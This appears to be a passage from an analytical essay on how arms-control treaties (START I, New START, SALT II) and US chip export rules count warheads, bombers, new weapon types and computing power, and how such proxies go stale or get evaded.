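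Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START on 8 April 2010, and it took effect the following February. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and nuclear bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all, including those not deployed. Within those ceilings each country could choose its own mix. For missiles, the warhead count was the number of reentry vehicles actually on them. (Each bomber counted as one warhead, under a separate convention.)

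Suppose a country has 50 missiles of a type that START I lists at ten warheads, and has loaded each with six:

START I: 50 × 10 = 500 warheads.

New START: 50 × 6 = 300 warheads.

Under START I, the 200 absent warheads still count toward the limit, so the owner gains nothing by leaving them off unless it has some of its downloading allowance left. Under New START, they don't count, so the owner can legally deploy 200 warheads elsewhere. The 50 missiles are unchanged, though, and the owner could later fill their 200 empty places as well.

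### Ten missiles a year

New START allowed each side 18 short-notice inspections a year to check the other side's declarations. Up to ten, called Type One, took place at bases with deployed weapons, and up to eight covered stored or converted equipment elsewhere.

At the start of a Type One inspection, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads were on each missile at the base. The inspectors picked a missile only after hearing these numbers, so the hosts could not adjust them to suit the choice. The hosts could cover the reentry vehicles to hide their design, but the inspectors still had to be able to count them.

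Ten missiles a year is a small sample, and how well it deters cheating depends on the scale of the cheating. Imagine a country with 400 single-warhead missiles that secretly adds two warheads to 40 of them, for 80 extra in all. If each inspection picks a missile at random, the chance that at least one of ten will find an overloaded missile is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent,

rising to 88 percent over two years. If the country cheats on only eight missiles, the chance in one year falls to about 18 percent, but then it has gained just 16 warheads, or 1 percent of the ceiling. That seems a reasonable bargain for both sides, as long as the inspections go on.

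In March 2023 a senior Russian diplomat announced that Moscow had stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces, including notices of missile tests, as Isachenkov (2023) reported in *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*. The resulting uncertainty shows in an American compliance report quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, which judged that Russia was probably close to the New START warhead limit for much of 2024 and "may have exceeded" it by a small number for part of the year. Without inspectors, a count of the warheads actually loaded on missiles becomes an intelligence estimate. An attributed total would have been easier to verify, since the United States could still have counted Russian silos and submarines from above and multiplied by the number of warheads assigned to each missile. It could not, however, have ruled out that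 some missiles carried more than their assigned number.

### The empty places

Actual-load counting leaves out the warheads a country could add to its missiles later. New START did not limit how many warheads a country could remove from its missiles or keep in storage, so a country could meet the ceiling by moving warheads from missiles into storage. Pifer wrote in 2010 that the United States planned to comply largely this way, and he saw this as an advantage because, if Russia cheated, the United States could increase its deployed warheads to perhaps more than 3,000 within months.

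Recent figures support his claim. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (2026) estimates that about 1,370 American warheads were on ballistic missiles in February 2026. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Ready to Deploy More Nukes Once Arms Control Treaty Ends*, the 400 deployed Minuteman IIIs carried one each, which leaves about 970 for the Tridents. The Navy had planned for at most 240 operational launch tubes under New START.

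| | Estimated load, February 2026 | At START I's original numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 400 Minuteman IIIs | 400 | 400 × 3 = 1,200 |
| 240 Trident IIs | about 970 | 240 × 8 = 1,920 |
| Total | about 1,370 | 3,120 |

The right-hand column approximates fairly well how many warheads the United States could deploy if it filled these missiles. START I's over-count therefore measured how large a force could become without new missiles.

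Reaching 3,120 would be harder than the table suggests. It would take 1,750 of the roughly 1,930 warheads in storage, but some of those are for bombers, and several hundred are due for retirement before 2030. The War Zone's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean* notes that at least some Minuteman IIIs would also need new payload buses, the stages that aim and release several warheads. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates that Russia could also, in theory, add hundreds of warheads to the missiles and bombers it has already deployed.

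### After 5 February 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it. In September 2025 the Kremlin had offered to observe the treaty's numerical limits for another year, without verification. Donald Trump said the idea sounded good but later decided against it. In a statement quoted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), he called New START "badly negotiated", said Russia was violating it, and asked for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty".

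The immediate worry was uploading, which means putting warheads back on missiles. Two days before the expiry, Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiators on New START, warned senators that Russia could sprint ahead in a race to upload, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. This does not really contradict Pifer, since he was describing how far the United States could go and she was worried about who would get there first. General Thomas Bussiere said before the expiry that the American Air Force was "ready and prepared to execute" an order to add capacity.

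Neither government appears to have announced that it has started uploading warheads. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When the six months were up, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue at all (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In July, Moscow's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, said the treaty had lapsed because Washington was ready to use its "breakaway nuclear capability", apparently meaning its stored warheads, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*New START Treaty Not Extended*, 2026). In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

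On 19 November 2026 Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement contains no steps toward limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and they set no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump wants China in the next treaty. But China has a little over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, so it has less reason to accept a limit, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Those stockpile figures include warheads in storage, which neither START I nor New START counted.

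## Why were bombers counted below what they could carry?

START I and New START both counted heavy bombers, which can fly between continents, as carrying fewer weapons than they could. The negotiators knew the counts were too low. American negotiators in particular wanted to favor slow bombers over fast missiles. By the time of New START, neither country normally kept nuclear weapons on its bombers, so there was also no load to inspect.

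### The START I numbers

Under START I, the number of warheads counted for a bomber depended mainly on whether it was equipped to carry long-range nuclear cruise missiles, which are small pilotless jets released far from their targets. Article III of the treaty text published by the U.S. State Department gives these numbers, and Article V limits how many cruise missiles each bomber may carry.

| Type of bomber | Warheads counted | Most cruise missiles allowed |
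|---|---|---|
| American, with cruise missiles, first 150 aircraft | 10 | 20 |
| American, with cruise missiles, beyond 150 | As many as it has equipment for | 20 |
| Soviet, with cruise missiles, first 180 aircraft | 8 | 16 |
| Soviet, with cruise missiles, beyond 180 | As many as it has equipment for | 16 |
| Either country's, with only bombs or short-range missiles | 1 | None |

A fully equipped cruise-missile bomber below the threshold therefore counted at half its load. The American commentary published by the Federation of American Scientists gives the number of cruise missiles that could escape the count in this way:

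United States: 150 × (20 − 10) = 1,500

Soviet Union: 180 × (16 − 8) = 1,440

These figures leave out bombs and short-range missiles. A bomber could carry a full load of those and still count as one warhead.

The thresholds stopped the discount from growing with the size of the fleet. Some American B-52Hs had equipment for 12 cruise missiles and others for 20, so any B-52H beyond the first 150 aircraft would have counted as 20, unless the United States declared the two versions as separate variants. With 160 bombers equipped for 20 missiles each, the count would have been

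(150 × 10) + (10 × 20) = 1,700 warheads, against 160 × 20 = 3,200 missiles.

According to the commentary, the stricter rule for the extra aircraft was a compromise meant to ease Soviet worries that the basic rule counted too few weapons.

START I also applied a type rule to bombers. If one bomber of a type was equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles, every bomber of that type counted as equipped for them, except those the other side could tell apart. The treaty also banned cruise missiles that carried more than one nuclear weapon, which would have let a country double a bomber's load without adding a missile.

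### A discount with a purpose

The argument for the discount was that bombers are poor weapons for a surprise attack. A missile can reach another continent in about half an hour, while a bomber takes many hours and its crew can turn back. Pifer adds that bombers have to get past air defenses, which the treaties did not limit. He also writes that the United States had sought preferential treatment for bombers for about 40 years.

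The discount let a country deploy more weapons under the ceiling by putting them on bombers instead of missiles. A Soviet SS-18 missile used up ten places for its ten warheads, while a Soviet bomber with 16 cruise missiles used up eight. START I's lower ceiling for missile warheads added to this advantage by reserving at least 1,100 of the 6,000 places for bombers. The United States could have filled those 1,100 places with 110 cruise-missile bombers, counted at ten each, that could carry 2,200 cruise missiles in total.

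Counting ten weapons per aircraft was inaccurate for most of these aircraft, as was counting one for nearly any bomber with a full load of bombs. But a government that wants fewer missiles and doesn't much mind bombers has good reason to agree to such numbers. A counting rule also determines how much of the limit each weapon uses up, so a false count can be useful if it makes the less dangerous choice use up less.

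The United States had other reasons to like the discount. In September 1990, under START I's rules, bombers accounted for 2,353 American warheads (10,563 − 8,210) and only 855 Soviet ones (10,271 − 9,416). The Washington Post reported that year that "deliberate undercounting of bomber weapons" would leave room for planned American production of 1,633 short-range attack missiles and at least 1,200 advanced cruise missiles. Those plans already existed, so they aren't evidence that the discount steered American forces toward bombers, and it may only have protected a choice the Air Force had already made.

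Bombers are also useful in ordinary wars, which gave the United States a reason to protect them that had little to do with nuclear stability. When American officials were preparing for START III, a treaty the two countries never concluded, Defense Secretary William Cohen warned that lower limits might cost the country some of its bombers, and with them the kind of conventional force it had used in Kosovo. The United States hoped to soften the effect by negotiating "counting-rule" relief, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *For Bombers, Does START Equal Stop?*

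### One warhead per bomber

Article III of the *New START Treaty* replaced these numbers with a count of one nuclear warhead for each deployed heavy bomber, however many it can carry. The maximum load was 16 to 20 weapons, according to the Arms Control Association.

New START counted the warheads actually loaded on missiles. The same rule would have put every bomber at zero, because neither country kept nuclear weapons on its bombers from day to day, so the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead. The American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* describes that number as a balance between the absence of weapons on board and the bombers' ability to deliver weapons stored at or near their bases. It justifies the low number on the grounds that bombers are not "fast-flying, first-strike weapons".

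Inspectors could check whether a deployed bomber had nuclear weapons on board, but the bombers' weapons were kept in bunkers. Hans Kristensen, who tracks nuclear forces for the Federation of American Scientists, wrote in 2010 that American officials had wanted to count the actual number of bomber weapons, but Russia refused because it did not want inspectors in the storage bunkers at its bomber bases.

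That refusal explains the lack of a real count, but not why the agreed number was as low as one per bomber. Kristensen asked why the negotiators had not chosen ten, the number START I used for American cruise-missile bombers, or twelve, which he gave as a medium load. Neither number would have required anyone to open a bunker. Pifer, who supported the treaty, called the choice "somewhat arbitrary".

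Bombers were probably counted this way partly because a higher number would have used up much of the treaty's warhead limit. The United States had 44 nuclear-capable B-52s and 16 B-2s, according to New Paradigms Forum's *The "New START" Agreement*, a critical review of the treaty. Counted at ten warheads each, those 60 aircraft would have used 600 of the 1,550 warheads allowed, instead of 60. Kristensen notes that both governments had resisted significant changes to their forces during the talks.

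### How many weapons the rule left out

Kristensen estimated how many weapons the rule left uncounted by applying it to the forces of 2010. From his estimates of the strategic warheads each country had deployed, including weapons for bombers, he subtracted what the total would be if each bomber counted as one warhead.

| | Estimated warheads | Count under New START | Left uncounted |
|---|---|---|---|
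| United States | 2,100 | 1,650 | 450 |
| Russia | 2,600 | 1,740 | 860 |

The count left out about 1,310 warheads, which Kristensen said was more than Britain, China, France, India, Israel and Pakistan had combined. At the Russian base of Engels, for example, 36 bombers would count as 36 weapons, though the bunkers might hold hundreds.

The rule also made the treaty's ceiling much easier to meet. By Kristensen's figures, the United States had to remove only 100 warheads from its count to reach 1,550, and Russia 190. If the treaty had counted every bomber weapon, the United States would have had to remove 550 and Russia 1,050.

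The treaty's defenders disputed the significance of the uncounted weapons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Some Thoughts on the Bomber Counting Rule* (2010) argues that the rule counted too many weapons if "deployed" means loaded on an aircraft, because the true number was then zero, and too few if it includes weapons stored at an active bomber base. The Center also pointed out that American satellites could still track the number of Russian bombers, and that the United States had learned a good deal about what those bombers could carry from 15 years of START I.

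The point about definitions is correct, but it doesn't answer Kristensen's objection. A weapon in a bunker beside the runway is much closer to use than one in a distant depot, and the United States had recognized this by counting weapons stored at its bomber bases under the Moscow Treaty. According to Kristensen, it had moved large numbers of bombs and cruise missiles from those bases to central storage over the previous five years, leaving only those it meant to count. New START removed that incentive because each bomber counted as one warhead, whether its base held ten weapons or several hundred.

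The Center suggested that if either side gained an advantage from the rule, it was the United States, because it had more nuclear-capable bombers. Kristensen's figures suggest that Russia gained more, since the rule left out nearly twice as many Russian weapons as American ones. But Russia had not counted its bomber weapons at all under the Moscow Treaty, so the new rule gave it a higher total than its earlier method would have.

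### When a discount becomes a loophole

The discount makes sense only while the aircraft that receive it are slow and can be recalled. To keep them that way, START I banned ballistic missiles launched from aircraft and barred both sides from putting long-range nuclear cruise missiles on airplanes originally built for another purpose, such as carrying cargo. Together with the caps of 20 and 16 cruise missiles per bomber, these rules limited what a country could load onto an aircraft that counted as ten or eight warheads.

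New START dropped these restrictions. The Heritage Foundation's *An Independent Assessment of New START* (2010) argues that Russia could therefore have put intercontinental missiles, each with several warheads, on an aircraft and counted the whole load as one warhead. The United States had tested launching an intercontinental missile from an aircraft decades earlier, and a Moscow publication had suggested during the talks that Russia buy air-launched missiles based on its submarine missiles.

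Heritage goes too far in concluding that New START set no real limit on warheads, because each deployed bomber still took one of the 700 places for deployed missiles and bombers, and a fleet of missile-carrying aircraft would have been expensive and easy to see. But the underlying objection is sound. The treaty gave the discount to anything that qualified as a heavy bomber, whether or not its weapons were slow, so a country could in principle have kept the discount while building the kind of weapon the discount was supposed to discourage.

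A less exotic problem was that New START let countries use the places they saved on bombers for missiles. START I had largely prevented this with its separate ceiling for missile warheads, but New START had none. For the 60 American bombers, the difference is

counted at ten each: 1,550 − 600 = 950 places left for missile warheads

counted at one each: 1,550 − 60 = 1,490 places left.

The rule was meant to favor slow weapons, but it left room under the ceiling for 540 more fast ones. This comparison overstates the effect somewhat, because the negotiators would probably have agreed on a higher ceiling if each bomber had counted as ten. Even so, counting bombers below what they can carry does little to reduce reliance on missiles if the owner can use the freed room for more missile warheads.

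A discount becomes a loophole when a country can claim it without doing what it was meant to encourage. An exemption for some uses of computing power could be abused in the same way if developers could claim it and then use the computers for something else.

### How a bomber left the count

Both treaties also let a country convert a bomber to carry only conventional weapons, after which the bomber counted as zero warheads. A full exemption needs stronger safeguards than a discount, because the country still has a working bomber that it could convert back to carry nuclear weapons.

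START I prohibited either side from turning a conventional bomber back into a nuclear one. A bomber converted to conventional use had to look different from nuclear bombers of the same type and could not share a base with them. Each side also had to store its bombers' nuclear weapons at least 100 kilometers from its conventional bomber bases. The treaty limited each side to a combined total of 75 conventional bombers, training bombers and former bombers (such as those rebuilt as tankers).

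Under New START, the owner could convert a bomber by any method, as long as the aircraft could no longer use nuclear weapons and the other side could confirm the result. One method was to alter the points under the wings where the weapon racks attach. After converting a bomber, the owner had to keep it on the ground at a viewing site for 30 days so inspectors could examine it. For the first conversion of each type, the owner also had to hold an exhibition to show the other side what had changed.

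A country could destroy an unwanted bomber by cutting off a wing or the tail, or by cutting the body in two. The cut had to be somewhere that was obviously not a joint, presumably so that nobody could bolt the pieces back together. The wreckage then had to stay visible to satellites for 60 days.

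## What happened when a new technology fitted no category?

The counting rules in SALT II, START and New START sorted weapons into categories the negotiators already knew, and some later weapons did not clearly fit any of them. American export rules for computers had a similar problem, because they sort machines by measured performance and engineers kept changing which tasks the machines did well.

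### The SS-25: new missile or old one improved?

SALT II allowed each side one new type of ICBM, and a missile counted as new if it differed from existing ones by more than 5 percent in size or weight. In October 1982 the Soviet Union began testing the ten-warhead SS-24 and declared it as its one new type. On 8 February 1983 it tested another missile, the single-warhead SS-25. The United States called the SS-25 a forbidden second new type, but the Soviet Union said it was a modernized version of the SS-13, which it had deployed in the late 1960s.

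Both missiles had three stages and burned solid fuel, so the dispute was about throw-weight. The Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984) explains that American officials believed the SS-25 could carry much more than the SS-13 but had trouble proving it. The United States had never obtained complete data on the older missile, which the Soviet Union had tested in the mid-1960s, when American surveillance was poorer. The Soviets encrypted much of the SS-25's telemetry, and the American ships that monitored its impact area were reportedly out of operation during at least one test. The Soviet Union replied that the Americans had miscalculated the SS-13's throw-weight.

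A 5 percent rule works only if both missiles can be measured to within a few percent. Suppose the old missile's throw-weight is estimated at 600 kilograms, give or take 15 percent. The true figure then lies between 510 and 690 kilograms, so the limit for its successor lies between about 535 and 725. A new missile that carried 700 kilograms might or might not be legal.

The Reagan administration also accused the Soviet Union of breaking the rule that a single warhead must make up at least half the throw-weight. Its intelligence sources put the SS-25's warhead at 40 to 50 percent. The Soviets said it was above half, and implied that they had flown a lighter instrument package in place of the real warhead.

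The two governments could discuss compliance disputes in private at the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body created under SALT I. The United States raised the SS-25 there and with the Soviet ambassador, but the commission could not rule against either side. In January 1984 the administration called the missile a probable violation, and in February 1985 it dropped the word "probable". That June, the Soviet government insisted that the "old missile SS-13" was "being modernized in strict accordance" with the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*. The first SS-25s entered service the same year.

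By early 1986 the Soviets had flown the SS-25 more than 20 times. Gertz (1986) reported in the Washington Times that American intelligence had concluded the missile was completely different from the SS-13 and carried 50 percent more weight. When Reagan gave up the SALT limits that May, he cited the SS-25's continuing deployment among his reasons.

In the figures the two sides later exchanged for START I, the SS-13 had a throw-weight of 600 kilograms and the SS-25 had a throw-weight of 1,000. START used its own definition of throw-weight, so the comparison is imperfect. But a gap of two-thirds is hard to explain by a difference in definitions, so the American charge was probably right.

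The Federation of American Scientists thought the violation posed no threat, because many American analysts wanted both sides to build mobile, single-warhead missiles like this one. It also suspected that the Soviets had planned the loophole. After the two sides had agreed on the 5 percent rule, the Soviet delegation suddenly proposed restricting only increases in size, which would have allowed any number of smaller new missiles. The Federation thought the American negotiators should have listed the missiles that each side could modernize, just as they had banned the SS-16 by name. A list would have taken little effort in 1979 and would have removed the need to determine the SS-13's weight.

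### New START's clause for new kinds of weapons

The drafters of New START expected new kinds of weapons. Article V allowed a party that believed "a new kind of strategic offensive arm is emerging" to raise the matter in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the treaty's joint body, but went no further. Vaddi and Acton (2020) argue in *A ReSTART for U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* that the two governments would then have had to agree on whether and how to count the weapon, and would almost certainly have deadlocked. The country developing the weapon could deploy it in the meantime.

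Two Russian weapons tested the clause. One, Avangard, is a glider that a large rocket carries up and releases. It reenters the atmosphere early and glides to its target at more than five times the speed of sound, rather than following an ordinary warhead's high arc. Russia began fielding it in 2019. New START already counted the rocket as an ICBM, so Russia accepted that Avangard counted too, and nobody had to invoke Article V. This was partly luck, since a similar glider on a different rocket might not have fit the treaty's definitions.

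Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead and enough range to cross an ocean. It is a strategic weapon, but it is neither a ballistic missile nor a bomber. Russia held that counting it would require an amendment to the treaty, which Russia could refuse.

The dispute affected the debate over extending New START. The Congressional Research Service describes one group of American analysts who wanted to refuse an extension unless Russia agreed to count its new weapons. Others answered that most of these weapons would not enter service until the late 2020s, so the two countries could extend the treaty first and negotiate afterwards. The countries extended it in February 2021 but never settled whether the new weapons would count. Russia announced a test of its Poseidon torpedo in October 2025, and the treaty expired less than four months later, still without covering it.

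### Acton and Vaddi's default rule

James Acton and Pranay Vaddi, then both at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposed that a successor treaty should count new kinds of weapons automatically. A weapon would be a new kind if it met four conditions:

1. It has strategic range, meaning that it can reach the other country's homeland from where it is deployed.
2. No other provision of the treaty already counts it.
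3. Neither side had deployed it before the treaty took effect.
4. It is not on an agreed list of exempt weapons.

Such a weapon would count from the start, and the two sides would negotiate only the practical details, such as inspections. The owner would have to report each one when it left the factory and say where it was deployed. Every year, each side would declare which weapons under development might qualify.

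The list of exemptions addresses an American worry that a loose definition would let Russia challenge US conventional forces. Russia wanted non-nuclear weapons of strategic range to count. Vaddi and Acton would apply the rule to both nuclear and non-nuclear weapons but exempt some types, including non-nuclear cruise missiles. A second list would give examples of weapons that do count, such as ground-launched, nuclear-armed cruise missiles with intercontinental range. Weapons that the negotiators had already debated and left out would stay out, so that neither government could later use the clause to add a weapon it had failed to get included.

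The proposal sets specific rules for weapons that are already known, rather than relying on the default. Ground-launched gliders with a range above 5,500 kilometers would get their own category under the main limits, as would nuclear-powered torpedoes. Each torpedo would be assumed to carry one warhead, so a submarine with six launch tubes and eight torpedoes would add six launchers, eight delivery vehicles and eight warheads to the count. The proposal would ban nuclear-powered cruise missiles, which Russia was also developing, mainly because testing them is dangerous.

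The main attraction of the default is that it gives a weapon's owner a reason to settle the details, because the weapon counts while the two sides are deadlocked. Under Article V, a weapon stayed uncounted until both sides agreed to count it, so its owner gained from delay.

A government can still deny that its weapon has strategic range. The proposal calculates a glider's range by assuming that it never flies faster than it has in tests, so a country could get a shorter official range by testing it at lower speeds. START I's 40 percent rule guarded against a similar trick by setting a minimum, but the glider definition has no minimum.

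### Four measures of a powerful computer

American export rules for computers have gone through more revisions than any of these treaties. Officials restrict sales of the most powerful machines because buyers can use them to design weapons or break codes, and more recently to train AI models. The rules define "powerful" by a numerical threshold, which officials have changed several times.

From 1991, export rules measured computers by composite theoretical performance, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Ordinary computers soon exceeded every threshold. For civilian buyers in countries such as Russia and China, the United States set the threshold at 7,000 MTOPS in 1996 and had raised it to 190,000 by early 2002. In 1999, Apple advertised a desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, as a supercomputer that fell under the export rules. The formula also worked poorly for clusters,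 in which a buyer links many ordinary machines into a powerful one.

In April 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance. This is the number of 64-bit calculations a machine can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by 0.9 for vector processors, which scientific supercomputers used, or by 0.3 for non-vector processors. The first threshold was 0.75, so a machine with non-vector processors reached it at 2.5 trillion calculations per second (0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75).

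The adjusted peak performance formula suited weapons simulations, which need precise numbers, but it did not suit AI. Neural networks train well on short, imprecise numbers of 16 bits or fewer, and the formula did not count any calculations on such numbers. Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip of 2020, could do at most 19.5 trillion 64-bit operations per second but 312 trillion 16-bit ones, so the formula left out most of what made the chip valuable.

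The rule of 7 October 2022, which JD Supra describes as aimed squarely at China's supply and production of advanced chips, used a different formula. It multiplied operations per second, in trillions, by the length of the numbers in bits. For the A100 this gives

312 × 16 = 4,992.

The rule covered chips that scored 4,800 or more and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second condition made sense because training a large model takes thousands of chips in constant communication. But designers could easily avoid the rule by slowing a chip's connection. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with the same score and a connection of 400 gigabytes per second. In March 2023 it added the H800, a version of the newer H100 with its connection cut from 900 to 400. Both were legal to sell to China and still very good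 for training AI.

The Commerce Department closed this gap on 17 October 2023 with one of three rules that the National Law Review's *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* describes as updates to the previous year's. The rule dropped the connection speed criterion, so a chip needed a license if its score, now called total processing performance (TPP), reached 4,800. This covered both the A800 and the H800.

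The 2023 rule also added a density test, because a manufacturer could otherwise have sold several smaller chips in place of one large one. Performance density is the TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters. A data-center chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 was restricted if its density was at least 5.92. If Nvidia had cut the A100 design into three equal parts, each part would have had

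TPP: 4,992 ÷ 3 = 1,664

Density: 1,664 ÷ 275 = 6.05

and the rule would have caught all three. Parts a quarter of the size would have escaped, with a TPP of 1,248, but linking up that many small chips costs money and speed.

The three formulas give quite different weights to the short numbers on which AI depends:

| Measure | Adopted | Weight of a 64-bit operation | Weight of a 16-bit operation |
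|---|---|---|---|
| Composite theoretical performance | 1991 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Adjusted peak performance | 2006 | 1 | 0 |
| Total processing performance | 2022, named in 2023 | 1 | 1/4 |

The officials' choice of adjusted peak performance was understandable in 2006, when few people had a reason to care about 16-bit arithmetic on a supercomputer.

Nvidia designed around the 2023 rule too. A lower tier of restrictions began at a TPP of 2,400, and Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368. None of the formulas counted the H20's very fast memory, which matters a great deal when a finished model is answering questions. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a license because of its memory and connection speed, but it relented within months.

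By January 2026 American policy had moved toward allowing sales of some advanced chips to China under conditions. One capped shipments of a chip to China and Macau at 50 percent of those to American customers, according to the Federal Register (2026). Another required an independent laboratory to confirm each shipment's technical capabilities before it left the country.

### Whose computing power is it?

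All these measures were designed on the assumption that a country gained computing power by importing chips. Cloud computing made that assumption false, because a company in Beijing can rent chips located in another country. The Commerce Department had concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

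The 2023 rules had already begun to restrict chips by the buyer's ownership as well as by location. They required a license to ship restricted chips anywhere in the world if the buyer's ultimate parent company had its headquarters in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement still applied to subsidiaries abroad, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But a Chinese company could still rent computing power from a data center that someone else owned.

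A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers renting. Suppliers need a license for restricted chips if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in those same countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the total covers one data center or several "linked" ones, which share work and data as a single system. The rule also applies if a data center takes on such customers after receiving the chips.

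Take a data center in Norway with 1,000 H100s, each with a TPP of about 15,800. If it rents them all to a Norwegian company, the new rule does not apply. If it rents them to the Norwegian subsidiary of a Chinese company, the total is

1,000 × 15,800 = 15.8 million TPP,

and the chips need a license. Nothing about the chips or the building has changed.

This is an attribution convention because it assigns the chips' computing power to the country where the user's parent company has its headquarters. It also apparently uses the chips' rated performance, so a rented chip that sits idle adds as much to the total as one that runs all day. START I similarly counted an SS-18 missile as ten warheads even if it carried fewer.

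The AI Diffusion Rule, which the United States issued in January 2025, used another kind of attribution. It would have given many countries an allocation of TPP, and chips would normally have counted against the allocation of the country where they were located. According to guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security, a company with a special authorization would have had its own allocation, and its chips would no longer have counted against the host country's. The government never enforced the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinds it.

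It is not yet clear whether the new convention will hold, because data centers that already served such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get licenses. A customer could try to get around it by hiding its parent company behind other companies, so the Bureau requires data centers and chip exporters to investigate direct and indirect ownership. A customer could also rent 11 million TPP at each of three unlinked data centers, for a total of 33 million, without crossing the threshold at any of them, though it would struggle to train one model across all three.

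The threshold also limits how much computing power a customer can use at once, but not for how long. Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s. At 40 percent of their rated speed, they perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second and could train the 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP model from the first section in roughly 230 days. A developer willing to wait that long could train a large model without exceeding the limit, though not one at today's frontier.

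Finally, the rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose what to show people in online shops and on social media. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) justifies this by saying that such systems are less of a threat to national security. But the same chips can run a recommender system one week and train a language model the next, so how well the exemption works depends on how much the data center's operator knows about what its customers are doing.

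### How a proxy goes stale

The legal scholars Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock call the general problem "governance misspecification". People who write a rule have a purpose, such as keeping advanced computing from a rival's military, but they usually write the rule around a proxy, such as 7,000 MTOPS, because nobody could apply the purpose itself consistently. A rule is misspecified when following the proxy no longer serves the purpose. Winter and Bullock adapted the term from AI research, where a system can score well on the goal its designers wrote down without doing what they wanted.

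Some proxies become outdated even when no one tries to evade them. The MTOPS threshold came to cover desktop computers because all computers got faster, and adjusted peak performance came to overlook AI chips because useful work had shifted to numbers with fewer bits. Nvidia, by contrast, designed the A800 to stay within a published limit. Raising a threshold every few years can keep up with general progress, but it doesn't stop a company from designing its next product to fall just below the new threshold.

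A proxy can also be poor from the start. SALT II's 5 percent rule prohibited the SS-25, which many American analysts considered stabilizing, but did not restrict improvements in accuracy.

### Commissions, defaults and rewriting

A standing commission works best when both sides want the same answer and only need to agree on details. Such a commission did little about the SS-25, where one government would have had to give up a missile it had already built. A commission's powers are also limited. Vaddi and Acton note that New START's commission could adjust inspection procedures and similar matters, but changing the treaty's substantive obligations required an amendment.

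Parties agree to a default rule for new kinds of weapons in advance, so they do not need to agree again when a dispute arises. This makes the rule harder to negotiate, since each government has to accept limits on weapons it has not yet thought of. The rule also suits clearly new objects, like a nuclear-powered torpedo, better than gradual improvements. It would not have settled the SS-25 dispute, which was about whether the missile was new.

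Rewriting the metric can deal with gradual improvement, and one government can do it quickly. Commerce took a year and ten days to replace the rule that allowed the A800 with one that covered it. Rivals can also rewrite a metric together, but more slowly. SALT I limited the growth of silos to 10 to 15 percent but did not make clear whether this applied to depth, diameter or both. Seven years later, SALT II limited the growth in volume to 32 percent, according to the text published by The American Presidency Project. Widening a silo by 15 percent at the same depth increases its volume by almost exactly that amount (1.15² = 1.32).

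Drafters can also write some of the later changes into the rule itself. A January 2025 rule for chip factories exempts certain chips from a presumption that they are restricted if their transistor count is within a limit. That limit rises on a fixed schedule, to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*. The 50 percent cap on chip sales to China also adjusts automatically, because it is tied to American sales. Neither change needs a new negotiation, but a schedule depends on predicting the pace of progress, and a ratio depends on the quantity it follows staying relevant.

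Parties to an AI treaty will probably have to rewrite its rules, because most of the change in AI will be gradual. The American government could revise its chip rules without asking China, but treaty partners would have to trust someone to make the revisions. They could let a technical body adjust the metric within limits agreed in advance, and apply the stricter of two disputed values until it decided. They would also need to measure today's models carefully while they still can, since much of the SS-25 dispute was about a missile that nobody outside the Soviet Union had measured properly in the 1960s.

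## What do AI laws and treaty proposals count now?

The AI laws of the European Union, California, New York and Illinois all count training compute. Developers may train models above the thresholds in these laws, but doing so gives them duties such as assessing the model's dangers and reporting accidents. One draft treaty also counts training compute, but it would ban training above a threshold far lower than those in the laws.

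### The European Union's presumption

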